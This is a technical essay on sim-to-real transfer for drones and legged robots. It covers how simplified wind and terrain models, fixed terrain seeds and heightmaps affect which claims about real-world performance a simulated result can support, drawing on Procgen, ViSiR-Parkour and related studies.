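# Simplified terrain and wind in simulators: what the results show about deployed agents

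## Policies, simulators and the gap between them and the world

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of developing a machine's control rules in a computer simulation and then running them on the physical machine. Engineers use it for walking robots, drones and other machines that learn by trial and error. Every simulation is simpler than the world, and simulations for outdoor machines commonly generate the ground with a random-number formula and the wind with a short equation. How much engineers can infer about the physical machine from strong performance under those conditions depends on which parts of the simulation are wrong and on what they want to conclude.

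### A drone crossing hills

One example is a small drone that has to fly low across a range of hills in wind. The aircraft in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) provides realistic numbers. It has a mass of 2.59 kg, and the force of the wind on it grows with the square of the wind speed relative to the aircraft. With the paper's drag figures, a horizontal wind of 5 metres per second pushes with about 0.6 newtons, and one of 10 metres per second with about 2.3 newtons. The drone weighs about 25 newtons, so it must lean roughly five degrees to hold position in the stronger wind.

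Reinforcement learning, which improves a control rule through trial and reward, describes such a task with a few standard parts. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines them roughly as follows. The *state* is the whole situation, including the drone's position, speed and tilt, the ground around it and the wind. The *action* is what the drone does next, here the thrust of its four rotors. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The *reward* is a number the drone receives after each step, such as one point for each metre of progress and minus a hundred for a crash. Together these make up the *environment*.

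A *policy* is the rule that turns what the drone observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise its *return*, the total reward over a flight, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. A drone rarely observes the full state. Ours has a satellite positioning receiver and a downward range sensor but no wind gauge, so its policy can respond to wind only through the drift it causes.

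A *simulator* is a program that computes an approximate transition function and approximate sensor readings. In our example, it stores the hills as a heightmap, a grid with one ground height for each horizontal position, and fills the grid with smoothed random numbers. A number called the seed determines which random numbers are generated. "Fixed terrain noise" means that the seed never changes, so every training flight crosses the same hills. A "simplified wind model" might be one speed and direction everywhere, or a speed that rises with height by a formula.

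People accept these simplifications because they make simulation fast, repeatable and cheap. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which tested software for search-and-rescue drones, ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours on one eight-core computer, while each of its outdoor test flights needed two people. A simulator can also replay exactly the same hills and wind for two different policies, which no outdoor site can do, and a simulated crash breaks nothing. Solving the full equations of airflow over the hills at each step would lose much of the speed.

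### The reality gap and the performance gap

People often use "sim-to-real gap" for two separate things. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep them apart. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main component, for a drone in wind, is the gap in dynamics:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

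Here $\mathcal{M}_s$ and $\mathcal{M}_r$ are the simulated and real environments, $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ are their transition functions, and $D$ is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula averages that distance over states $s$ and actions $a$ that occur in reality. A second formula of the same form compares the sensor readings.

The *performance gap* belongs to one policy, written $\pi$. It is the difference between the policy's expected return $J$ in simulation and in reality:

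$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r,\pi)=\left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

Two invented cases show that the gaps are only loosely related. In both, the score is the share of flights that get across, and $D$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any single event. $D$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

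Suppose first that the simulator has a steady wind of 5 metres per second and the real wind is a steady 10. In a tenth of a second, a level, hovering drone picks up about 0.02 metres per second of drift in the simulator and about 0.09 outdoors. Both outcomes are certain and they differ, so $D$ has its worst possible value, 1, at every such step. But a policy that tilts the drone into the wind until the drift stops will cross the hills in both, with the drone leaning about one degree in the simulator and five outdoors.

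Suppose the simulator is perfect except that it omits a 0.2% chance, at each step over the real hills, of a downdraught that no policy survives. A crossing takes 1,000 steps, so the chance of finishing is 0.998 to the power 1,000, or 13.5%.

| | Distance per step (0 to 1) | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wind, half the true speed | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
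| Rare downdraught left out | 0.002 | 100% | 13.5% | 86.5 points |

The 1 in the top row is partly due to using total variation as $D$, which gives an error that is certain to occur the same value whether it is tiny or huge. Aljalbout and colleagues leave $D$ open, and a figure for the reality gap means little without knowing which measure produced it.

There is a theorem about the downdraught problem, the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's return can differ between two environments that differ by a known amount per step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the sharpest possible version. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two environments agree on them, it reads

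$$\left|V-\hat V\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

where $V$ and $\hat V$ are the returns in the two environments, $\epsilon_T/2$ is the largest total variation distance at any step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward keeps relative to the one before. Put in $\gamma=0.999$ and our 0.002. The highest possible return is 1,000, and the bound allows a gap of about 666. The older form of the lemma gives 1,998, twice the highest possible return, and so rules out nothing. Its proof lets the simulator misplace the same slice of probability again at each step, even after there is none left to misplace. Lobel and Parr show that their own bound cannot be improved with an example of just two states, one that pays 1 per step for ever and one that pays 0, where one environment has a small leak from the paying state to the other. That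 is the drone and its downdraught.

The lemma guarantees a small performance gap when the error per step is small enough and the task is short enough, but when the error per step is large, the gap can be any size. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) states a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits in reality, so bad physics in a valley where the drone never flies does not count toward the error.

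A large reality gap can also come with a small performance gap on physical robots. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, through a furnished office lobby. One simulation left out the physics of walking and moved the robot to wherever its commanded velocity would take it. The policy trained there reached the goal in 93.3% of simulated runs and 100% of real ones. A policy trained in the same simulator with legs, contacts and joint forces reached it in 60% and 40%, respectively.

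Leaving out the physics helped partly because it made simulation faster, giving the policy ten times as many steps of experience in less than half the time. It also helped that the policy only chose a velocity once a second, while the manufacturer's own controller did the walking and dealt with the physics missing from the simulator. The real-world test was limited to 15 indoor runs per policy, and Truong and colleagues say the approach would not suit a walking controller. The lesson probably carries over to the drone if the policy sends velocity commands to a good autopilot that handles the wind, but much less well if the policy sets the rotor thrusts itself.

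### Wrong numbers and missing physics

Some simulator errors are *parameter* errors, where the equation is right but a number in it is wrong, as when the real wind is stronger than the simulated wind. Others are *structural* errors, where the equation has no term for something that happens, such as gusts. Better measurement can correct a parameter error, but adjusting the existing numbers cannot supply a missing term.

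A simulator can match the average force of the wind and still have a structural error. Suppose the real wind has a mean speed of 8 metres per second and a turbulence intensity of 0.2, meaning that its standard deviation is a fifth of its mean. Because force grows with the square of speed, the average push on a hovering drone is 4% higher than in a steady wind of 8 metres per second. An engineer who tunes the simulator to match the average push will therefore set a steady wind of 8.16 metres per second. But a gust three standard deviations above the mean reaches 12.8 metres per second and pushes about two and a half times as hard. A policy can score perfectly in the steady simulator by holding a fixed lean of about three degrees. If the drone holds that lean for two seconds in the gust, it drifts about a metre and a half, which is a large distance beside a hillside.

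Domain randomisation, which draws simulator settings at random during training, can make up for a wrong setting if the range is wide enough, but not for an effect the simulator leaves out. Drawing a new steady wind for each flight would include flights at 12.8 metres per second. It would never include a jump from 8 to 12.8 within one flight. If gusts were added to the simulator, their strength would become another setting that could be wrong, and randomisation could then cover it.

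Experiments on drone models show how a missing physical effect can go unnoticed until the flying gets hard. *Crazyflow* (2026), which introduces a simulator for small drones, tests leaving out one effect at a time. Without the twist that a rotor exerts on the airframe as it speeds up, the mismatch between simulated and real flight grew, and the drone became unstable on the more challenging trajectories. In *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026), a controller flew smoothly between waypoints in a simplified model but lost height, overshot and used more power in a model with aerodynamic drag. Both flights were simulated, so the comparison shows what a simplified model can conceal but doesn't measure the gap between simulation and real flight.

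Simulated terrain has the same two kinds of error, in parameters and in structure. Generated hills that are 20% too low have a wrong parameter, while a noise formula that can only make smooth slopes has a structural error because it cannot produce cliffs. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in maps of real ground used for small drones. Its elevation data, from the US Geological Survey, has points 1 to 10 metres apart, depending on the place. A ridge that falls between the points is absent from the model, and the drone may fly dangerously close to it. If the model smooths over a gully, the drone flies higher above the ground than it should, which hurts a camera system that works only within a certain range of the surface. A finer grid would restore the ridge if survey data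 for it exist.

*Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on the future of drone computing, lists wind turbulence, motor delay and sensor noise among the unmodelled effects that cause simulation-trained models to fail on physical drones. It argues that higher fidelity alone is not enough, and that engineers also need to know which discrepancies matter for safety. That seems right, and which discrepancies matter depends on the claim being made.

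### Three claims from one simulated result

After the drone's policy has finished its simulated flights, someone may want to conclude that it can fail in a particular way, that it is better than another policy, or that it will succeed at a given rate in use. Each conclusion requires more of the simulator than the one before it.

One simulated flight is enough to show that a policy can fail in a certain way, provided the simulator is roughly right along that flight path. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the search for such a flight falsification, and treats it as a separate task from estimating how often failures happen. A simulated failure is still only a strong lead. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* reports eleven failures that a search-and-rescue team found in simulation, three of which were mistakes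 in the team's own rules for judging a test. The team field-tested six of the others on a real six-rotor drone. Most of these six were faults in how the software handled commands, such as ignoring an order to land while hovering. Such faults should carry over better than failures that depend on the shape of a gust, because the same code runs in the simulator and on the aircraft. A search that finds no failures proves little, because a simulator without gusts cannot produce a crash caused by one.

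Comparing two policies requires the simulator to treat both fairly. The signed version of the performance gap that Da and colleagues use, simulated score minus real score, makes the condition exact. Write $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the simulated scores and $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the signed gaps. Then A is better in reality exactly when

$$S_A-S_B>G_A-G_B$$

If a simulator overstates the scores of two policies by 30 points each, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when an error favours one of them. If the simulated wind is equally gentle at all heights, for example, a policy that flies close to the ridges to shorten its route may beat one that stays high, then lose to it over real ridges, where the air is rough.

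In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation models in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The main cause was a collision rule that let the simulated robot slide along a wall where the real one stops, which some policies had learned to use as a shortcut. After the researchers changed that rule and a few other settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. Comparing policies in simulation therefore requires enough simulated flights to rule out luck, and evidence that the simulator ranks policies of that kind correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes from such studies that only paired measurements in simulation and reality can establish a simulator's usefulness, however realistic it looks.

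Estimating a policy's real success rate requires knowing the gap, because the real rate is $S_A-G_A$ and nothing cancels $G_A$. Running more simulated flights does not measure the gap. If the drone crosses in 9,800 of 10,000 simulated flights, the usual 95% interval runs from about 97.7% to 98.3%. That interval is for the success rate in the simulator, and the real rate could be 70%.

The simulator also has to present each condition as often as the drone will meet it in the world. Suppose the drone succeeds in 99% of flights in light wind and 60% in strong wind, and that both figures are true of the real aircraft. If one simulated flight in ten has strong wind, the overall success rate is 95%. In a season when four flights in ten have strong wind, it is 83%, even though the policy is the same and the simulator's physics is flawless. The safety-validation survey notes that estimates of failure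 probability matter for acceptance and certification, where this kind of error would do the most harm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the quantity of interest as a policy's average score over a stated distribution of real environments, and estimates it from many simulated trials and a small number of real ones.

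## Checking whether a policy has memorised fixed terrain

If a drone trains and is tested over the same simulated hills, a perfect score may only mean that it has learned where those hills are. The score could then be misleading about how well the drone would fly over other hills, even in the same simulator. Checking for this takes no real flights, so it makes sense to do it before asking how the drone would perform in the real world.

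### How random numbers become hills

Independent random heights at every point would produce spiky terrain. The usual remedy is Perlin noise, which Ken Perlin devised in 1983 for computer graphics. His *Implementing Improved Perlin Noise* describes the aim as a random signal with the fine detail blurred out, and gives sand dunes as an example.

In one dimension, the hills are a line seen from the side. The program places grid points at regular intervals, sets the height at each to zero and gives each one a random slope, called a gradient. To find the height at a position between two grid points, it extends a straight line from each point along its slope and blends the heights of the two lines at that position.

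Suppose the gradients are 0.5 at position 0 and −1 at position 1, and we want the height at 0.25. The left-hand guess is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The right-hand guess is −1 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.75. The weight on the right-hand guess comes from a smoothing curve that rises from 0 at the left grid point to 1 at the right one:

$$s(t)=6t^5-15t^4+10t^3,\qquad s(0.25)\approx 0.104$$

The height is therefore 0.125 + 0.104 × (0.75 − 0.125), or about 0.19. Perlin's original curve, $3t^2-2t^3$, would have given 0.22. He replaced it because its curvature jumps at the grid points, which left visible grid marks on shaded surfaces. If the grid points are 100 metres apart and the height scale is 40 metres, our point is 25 metres along and 7.6 metres high. On two-dimensional ground, each point has four neighbouring grid points, so there are four guesses to blend.

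One layer of this noise has bumps of roughly one size. To put smaller bumps on the hillsides, the program adds a second layer with half the grid spacing and half the height, then a third with a quarter of each, and so on. In the second layer our point lies halfway between two grid points. If their gradients are 1 and 0.4, the guesses are 0.5 and −0.2, the blend is 0.15, and halving it adds 0.075. The total is now 0.265, or 10.6 metres. Halving the spacing and the height together leaves each layer as steep as the one before, so ground with five layers can be much steeper than ground with one. The small layers matter for a walking robot, which steps on them, but barely affect a drone.

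The seed fixes every gradient. An engineer can change the grid spacing, the height scale and the number of layers separately from the seed.

### Four ways to use a generator

Many generators also choose between kinds of ground, such as waves or stepping stones. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) writes such a generator as

$$c\sim\operatorname{Cat}(\alpha),\qquad \theta_c\sim\mathcal{U}(\theta_c^{\min},\theta_c^{\max}),\qquad h(x,y)=g_c(x,y,\theta_c)$$

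The program draws a terrain class $c$ with probabilities $\alpha$, draws that class's settings $\theta_c$ uniformly between fixed limits, and computes the height $h$ at each position. The seed enters through $g_c$. The *generator's range* is every terrain this procedure can produce, using any seed, any class with non-zero probability and any settings within the limits.

What a policy can memorise depends on how often training draws new terrain from its range. An *episode* is one attempt, from start to reset.

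| Set-up | What changes between episodes | Ground met in training |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed map | At most the starting point | One map |
| Fixed set of tiles, built once | The tile the robot starts on | Often a few hundred patches |
| New seed every episode | Where the hills are | A new map each time, always of the same character |
| New settings every episode | Where the hills are, and their height, spacing or type | A new map each time, of varying character |

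Common training code for walking robots uses the fixed set of tiles by default, for speed. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of robots at once on one graphics processor. The robots had to share one ground surface, which the simulator could not easily change each time a robot restarted. The team therefore built all the terrain at the start as adjacent 8-metre tiles and moved the robots between them. Robots restarted on a harder tile if they walked off their current one, and on an easier tile if they covered less than half their commanded distance.

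Later tools kept the design. Isaac Lab's *omni.isaac.lab.terrains* typically has fewer tiles than robots, and the program draws each robot's starting tile from the set. Genesis World also recommends tiling, and converts the ground into its collision shape when it builds the scene. One preset in mjlab's *Terrain* is a 10 by 20 grid of patches.

A grid of two hundred patches can contain fewer than two hundred distinct terrains. In the worked example in mjlab's documentation, four of the twenty columns are flat ground, eight are stairs and eight are random roughness. Step height ranges from 0 to 15 centimetres and depends only on the row, so the eight stair columns are identical. The grid therefore has one flat patch, nine different staircases and eighty rough patches, or about ninety distinct terrains.

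Some default setups use even less terrain. The rough-ground task in UniLab's *Procedural Terrain* trains a robot dog on a single 8-by-8-metre patch with seed 42, and the ground changes only if the user restarts the program. In MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Complex Terrain Locomotion*, the robot starts from one fixed position on a random heightmap at the basic level and from 25 preset positions at the advanced level.

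### What a fixed map lets a policy learn

On a fixed map, ground height depends only on position, so a policy that has memorised the map can earn the same reward as one that reads its range sensor. Training on that reward does not favour using the sensor.

Our drone gets its position from satellites. If the training map has a ridge at 340 metres, the policy can learn to be above 60 metres by that point, whatever the range sensor shows. Under a new seed the ridge might be at 280 metres, and the drone would hit it. The policy can also learn when to climb from a clock if every flight starts at the same place and cruises at 8 metres per second, because the drone then always reaches the ridge after about 42 seconds. Hiding both position and time from the policy may not be enough, since a policy with memory can calculate how far it has flown by adding up its velocity over time.

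Observations measured relative to the robot make memorising harder, and so do random starts. Rudin and colleagues' policy received the robot's velocities and joint angles, its previous action, and 108 distances between its body and the ground around it, but not its absolute position or the time. The robots walked in random directions at random speeds and received a random shove every ten seconds, so a memorised sequence of steps would soon have failed. MotrixLab's policy also has no absolute position among its 48 inputs, but at the basic level it starts from a fixed point and so repeats the same first few metres. In UniLab, the height readings go only to the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training and is not used on the finished robot.

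On rough ground, 108 relative heights are distinctive enough to identify a place, and a large network could learn to recognise them. A walking robot would probably gain little from this, because the right footstep depends on the ground underfoot whether or not the robot has been there before. Memorisation is a bigger concern for a drone choosing which valley leads through the hills, because recognising the place would help it a lot.

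*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) trained walking policies for 200 million steps on flat ground and then for 100 million on a heightfield made from Perlin noise. On a real robot dog, the policies coped with grass, concrete and moderate pushes. This is some reassurance that walking policies trained on simple terrain can work outdoors, but it is little evidence about tasks where knowing the map helps more.

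### Evidence from video games

The clearest experiments on memorised maps come from video games. In the best known, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates every level. For each game, they trained agents for 200 million steps on training sets of different sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and tested each agent on levels that were not in its training set.

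In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. With the total number of steps fixed, an agent gets about two million steps per level when trained on 100 levels but only about 20,000 when trained on 10,000, so it has far less chance to memorise any one level. The agents saw only a small image of the screen, which shows that a policy can memorise levels without being given coordinates.

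Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. An agent started at the first level, moved on when it succeeded, and went back to the beginning when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general, even though the training scores had risen steadily.

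Bigger networks did better on unseen levels in these experiments, although one might expect them to memorise more. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it has memorised its maps.

The figure of 10,000 is specific to these games and this length of training. A walking robot meets hundreds of different footholds on a single rough tile, so it may need fewer maps. A drone that has to find a route makes perhaps one or two route decisions on each map, which is closer to Procgen.

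More recent work also finds that variety matters. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that when agents were given recorded play to learn from, the diversity of the recordings mattered more in two Procgen games than how well the recorded player did. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) reports that a legged robot succeeded more often on unfamiliar terrain as its training set grew from 9 to 18 to 37 terrain types.

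A policy can also overfit to the generator itself. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) used four arcade-style games, each with five human-designed levels. In Zelda, an agent trained on only one of these levels scored 6.97 out of 8 there and between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, where an agent pressing buttons at random did about as well.

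The team then wrote a level generator for each game and gave the agent a new level every episode. In one version, the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, went up by 0.01 after each win and down by 0.01 after each loss. For each game, the table shows the scores of the agent that did best on the hardest generated levels, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Game | Hardest generated levels, unseen | Human-designed levels, average of five |
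|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 64% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

All four agents were tested on levels they had never seen, and only the Solarfox agent did as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. To see why, Justesen and colleagues reduced 1,000 generated levels of each game to points on a plane and plotted the human levels among them. The human Solarfox levels fell inside the clusters of generated ones, while all five human Boulderdash levels were distant outliers. One human Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers could not fully explain the agent's failure on the other four human Frogs levels. The Solarfox results come from a single training run, so the contrast between the games is more reliable than any single figure.

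### Running the held-out test

An engineer should set aside the test seeds before training begins, for instance seeds 1 to 10,000 for training and 20,001 to 20,200 for the test. The engineer should not use the test seeds to tune the training or to choose among saved versions of the policy, because the policy then starts to fit them too. Isaac Lab leaves the terrain seed unset by default, so the engineer has to choose one and record it. UniLab's ground changes only on a restart, so an engineer can easily mistake old terrain for new. Comparing the training and test heightmaps shows whether the terrain changed.

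Changing the seed does not change terrain that is generated without randomness. mjlab's example staircases, whose step heights are about 1.7 centimetres apart, are the same under every seed. For these, the engineer has to test on settings held out of training, such as a step height of 2.5 centimetres, which lies between two trained heights.

The next step is to train several copies of the policy on different numbers of maps, each for the same number of steps, and to score each copy on its own training maps and on the held-out ones. If that takes too much compute, Cobbe and colleagues suggest a single run on 500 levels.

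Both scores need many maps as well as many flights. Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of 1,000 flights. If each flight used a different map, the 95% interval would be about two percentage points either side. If the flights used only 50 maps, with 20 flights on each, and the policy always succeeded on some maps and always failed on the others, the interval would be about eight points either side.

For our drone, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

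| Training maps | Success on training maps | Success on held-out maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% |
| 100 | 94% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 94% |

With one map the policy has memorised the route. With 10,000 maps the two scores are almost equal, so memorising explains very little of the 95%. The small recovery in the training score is also plausible, because in many Procgen games the training score rose as levels were added past a certain point. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the easier levels in a large set helping the agent to learn the harder ones.

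A small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high. Two scores of 40% would mean that the policy had learned little, and Cobbe and colleagues found that this explained the small gap in some games. If the gap is still wide at 10,000 maps, the engineer should check whether the held-out maps came from different settings by mistake. If they did not, the next thing to try is drawing a new seed every episode.

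Two quicker checks work on an already trained policy. One is to move the starting point on the training map by fifty metres, which will usually break a memorised route. The other is to run the policy on the training map with range readings from a different map. If its score hardly changes, it was not using the sensor.

If the drone passes the test by crossing 94% of the held-out maps, the engineer can claim that it crosses about 94% of the terrains this generator produces at these settings, in this simulator's wind and physics. The claim doesn't extend to steeper hills, so some engineers also test slightly beyond the training range. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025), the test terrains went 20% past the training limits. The claim also doesn't cover cliffs, trees or soft soil if the generator can't make them. Even within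 the training range, random seeds can miss rare failures. If the policy fails on one map in a thousand, a test on fifty maps will miss the problem 95% of the time, so finding it takes a deliberate search.

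## From new terrain seeds to real ground

A policy that passes the test on held-out seeds can still meet ground that its generator could not produce from any seed. Some of that ground has an unfamiliar shape, such as a stack of pallets, which someone could add to the simulator. Other ground behaves in ways that a heightmap cannot represent, such as mud that gives way under a foot. Engineers can test a policy on unfamiliar shapes in simulation. Missing physics is harder to deal with, because they need either a better model of the ground or a reason to think that something else in the simulator had much the same effect on the robot. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots.

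### Shapes the generator never made

*ViSiR-Parkour* trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A2, to climb and jump across obstacle courses. Its generator made 37 types of terrain, including slopes, stairs, raised platforms, stepping stones and balance beams, and varied the sizes and layout within each type. It also joined different types end to end, which gives 37 × 36 = 1,332 possible ordered pairs. A *teacher* policy learned first, using height measurements taken directly from the simulated ground, with added errors of up to 2 centimetres. A *student* policy then learned from the teacher and from its own rewards, using simulated depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. Unlike the teacher, the student can run on a physical robot.

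The researchers held out four terrain types for testing: stones with irregular outlines, short beams that stick out from alternate sides, stacked pallets with gaps between the boards, and stacked rings. They also built courses that joined two of these, with a gap or a change of height between them. Each method had three tries on every test course, familiar or new, which came to 11,400 simulated runs. A run succeeded if the robot covered 8 metres within 30 seconds without falling or leaving the course. Three earlier methods, retrained on the same 37 types, took the same test.

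| Simulated terrain | *ViSiR-Parkour* | Strongest earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, single type | 92.4% | 70.3% |
| Familiar, types joined together | 82.2% | 59.4% |
| *Average, familiar* | 87.3% | 64.8% |
| New, single type | 66.9% | 31.1% |
| New, types joined together | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| *Average, new* | 52.6% | 25.6% |

The 52.6% average weights the two kinds of new course equally, and a different mix would change it a lot. The single and joined courses use the same four new shapes, so most of the drop from 66.9% to 38.3% probably comes from the joins, which are common on real ground. Thousands of runs give a precise score on these four shapes, but four is a small sample of the shapes a robot could meet, and the researchers chose all of them to test where the robot puts its feet.

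Testing policies only on familiar terrain can make the difference between them look smaller than it is on new terrain. A student trained only to copy the teacher, with no rewards of its own, scored 84.0% on familiar terrain, about three points below the full version. On new terrain it scored 42.8%, about ten points below.

The gain from training on 9, 18 and then 37 terrain types comes from an experiment with teacher policies. These get the ground's heights without a camera, so problems with depth images don't affect the result. All three teachers trained for 10,000 rounds, so the one with 37 types had about a quarter as much practice per type as the one with 9, but it still did best. However, a larger set is also more likely to include terrain close to the test shapes, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having more types.

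For the real-world test, the researchers built 12 indoor courses, mostly from familiar kinds of obstacle such as stairs, beams and stepping stones, and ran each one five times. The robot succeeded in 53 of 60 runs, or 88.3%. A second version, trained with the same teacher and on the same terrain, succeeded in 33, or 55.0%. The versions differed in how they handled camera noise. The better one trained on clean simulated images and, on the robot, used a learned program that computes clean depth from pairs of camera pictures. The other trained on images with artificial noise and used the camera's raw depth on the robot. On a single line of stepping stones, the first succeeded four times out of five and the second never did. So a policy can fail on familiar shapes because of the depth data it gets from its cameras.

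The real-world 88.3% was measured on different courses from the simulated 52.6% and 87.3%, so it is not the counterpart of the first, and its closeness to the second does not show that the performance gap is small. The team also filmed eight single crossings, including a stepladder, a rock pile, a picnic table and a staircase lying in a position that training had not included. Each film shows that the robot can make that crossing, but not how often it would.

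Besides varying the training terrain, researchers can improve a policy's performance on new shapes by changing how it processes the ground. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, trained policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, and a humanoid, Fourier GR-1. One network computes a short description of the ground around each point of a small heightmap that moves with the robot. A second network, an *attention* module, weights each point according to how the robot is moving and where its operator has told it to go, then passes the weighted sum to the rest of the policy. Training did not specify which points mattered, but the module learned to give the most weight to the places where the feet were about to land. This probably helps on new terrain because a robot that attends only to the patch it will stand on gets much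 the same input from a five-sided stone as from a square one.

He and colleagues first trained the humanoid on seven basic terrain types, including stairs, gaps and square stones. In simulation it then coped with types it had not trained on, namely pentagonal stones, a single line of stones, narrow pallets and repeated gaps. The attention-based network succeeded substantially more often on unseen terrain than three other networks. The team then added the new types to a second round of training, so the policies used on the physical robots had already trained on them. The team kept a separate obstacle course out of training, and both robots completed it every time in simulation. In the hardware runs, the humanoid got its terrain heights from a ready-made computer model of the course and a motion-capture system that tracked its position, so these runs tested its movement but not its perception.

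How well a policy does on new terrain depends heavily on which terrain counts as new, as a newer comparison shows. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid policy that receives only two small patches of the heightmap, around its next two predicted footsteps. They compared it with an attention-based design and a policy that received the whole map, on five terrain types not used in training. Performance hardly dropped. The footstep policy went from 84.6% on training terrain to 83.1% on new terrain, and the attention design from 84.3% to 83.6%.

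Those drops of about one point do not mean that the problem in *ViSiR-Parkour* is solved. Heyrman and colleagues scored robots by the share of the commanded distance they covered, so a robot that falls near the end still gets most of the score. Two of their five new terrain types were long, gentle waves and a rougher version of the random ground used in training. The ranking also depended on the terrain type, with the footstep policy ahead of the attention design on gaps (77.7% to 69.8%) but behind it on pallets (81.0% to 87.1%).

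Heyrman and colleagues then put the training and test floors inside corridors with tall walls about 1.3 metres apart. On floors with sparse footholds, the policy that received the whole map covered only 42.7% of the commanded distance, against 74.2% for the footstep policy. The robot never needed to step on the walls, but they filled part of its map with heights it had not encountered in training. New surroundings can therefore worsen a policy's performance even when the ground underfoot is familiar.

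To make claims about new terrain shapes, an engineer should hold out whole terrain types as well as seeds, include some joined courses, and publish the score for each type. The results support claims about the shapes tested in that simulator and a reasonable guess about similar shapes.

### What a heightmap leaves out

A heightmap stores only one height for each position, so it cannot represent one surface above another. A picnic table becomes a solid block. For the drone in the hills, a power line across a valley becomes either a thin wall that reaches the ground or nothing at all. He and colleagues list confined spaces as a limitation of their own maps. The teacher in *ViSiR-Parkour* avoided this problem by using three values at each position, for the top surface, its underside, and the first surface below it. Grid spacing can also hide a foothold, just as it can hide a ridge from a drone,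 so He and colleagues advise that stepping stones should be wider than 10 centimetres on a map with points 10 centimetres apart.

Finer grids and extra layers improve the shape of simulated ground, but the ground stays rigid. A foot may slip on it if the simulator includes friction, but it never sinks. Grains don't flow out from under the foot, stones don't roll, and grass doesn't catch the leg as it swings forward. *GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the shapes *geometric terrain* and the forces the ground exerts *physical terrain*. Its generator for two-legged robots adds these forces with short formulas.

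Sinking matters because it costs energy. Lynch, Pusey and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient, Responsive, and Robust Hopping on Deformable Terrain*, write the balance for a robot that lands on one foot at a time as

$$E_{k+1}=E_k+E_{\text{inj}}-E_{\text{loss}}$$

where $E_k$ is the robot's mechanical energy when it lands for the $k$-th time, $E_{\text{inj}}$ is the energy its motors add before the next landing, and $E_{\text{loss}}$ is the energy it loses. Sand, soil and snow yield when the foot pushes harder than a threshold, and the threshold rises with depth. Below the threshold, the robot's push lifts the robot. Above it, some of the push goes into moving the ground.

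In their simplest ground model, resistance grows in proportion to depth and the ground does not spring back. A foot pressing with 300 newtons on ground whose resistance grows by 30,000 newtons per metre sinks 1 centimetre and loses 1.5 joules to the ground. On ground a quarter as stiff, it sinks 4 centimetres and loses 6 joules. Doubling the force, as a faster gait might, quadruples the loss. A rigid simulator leaves out this loss, so training in one does not teach a policy to avoid it.

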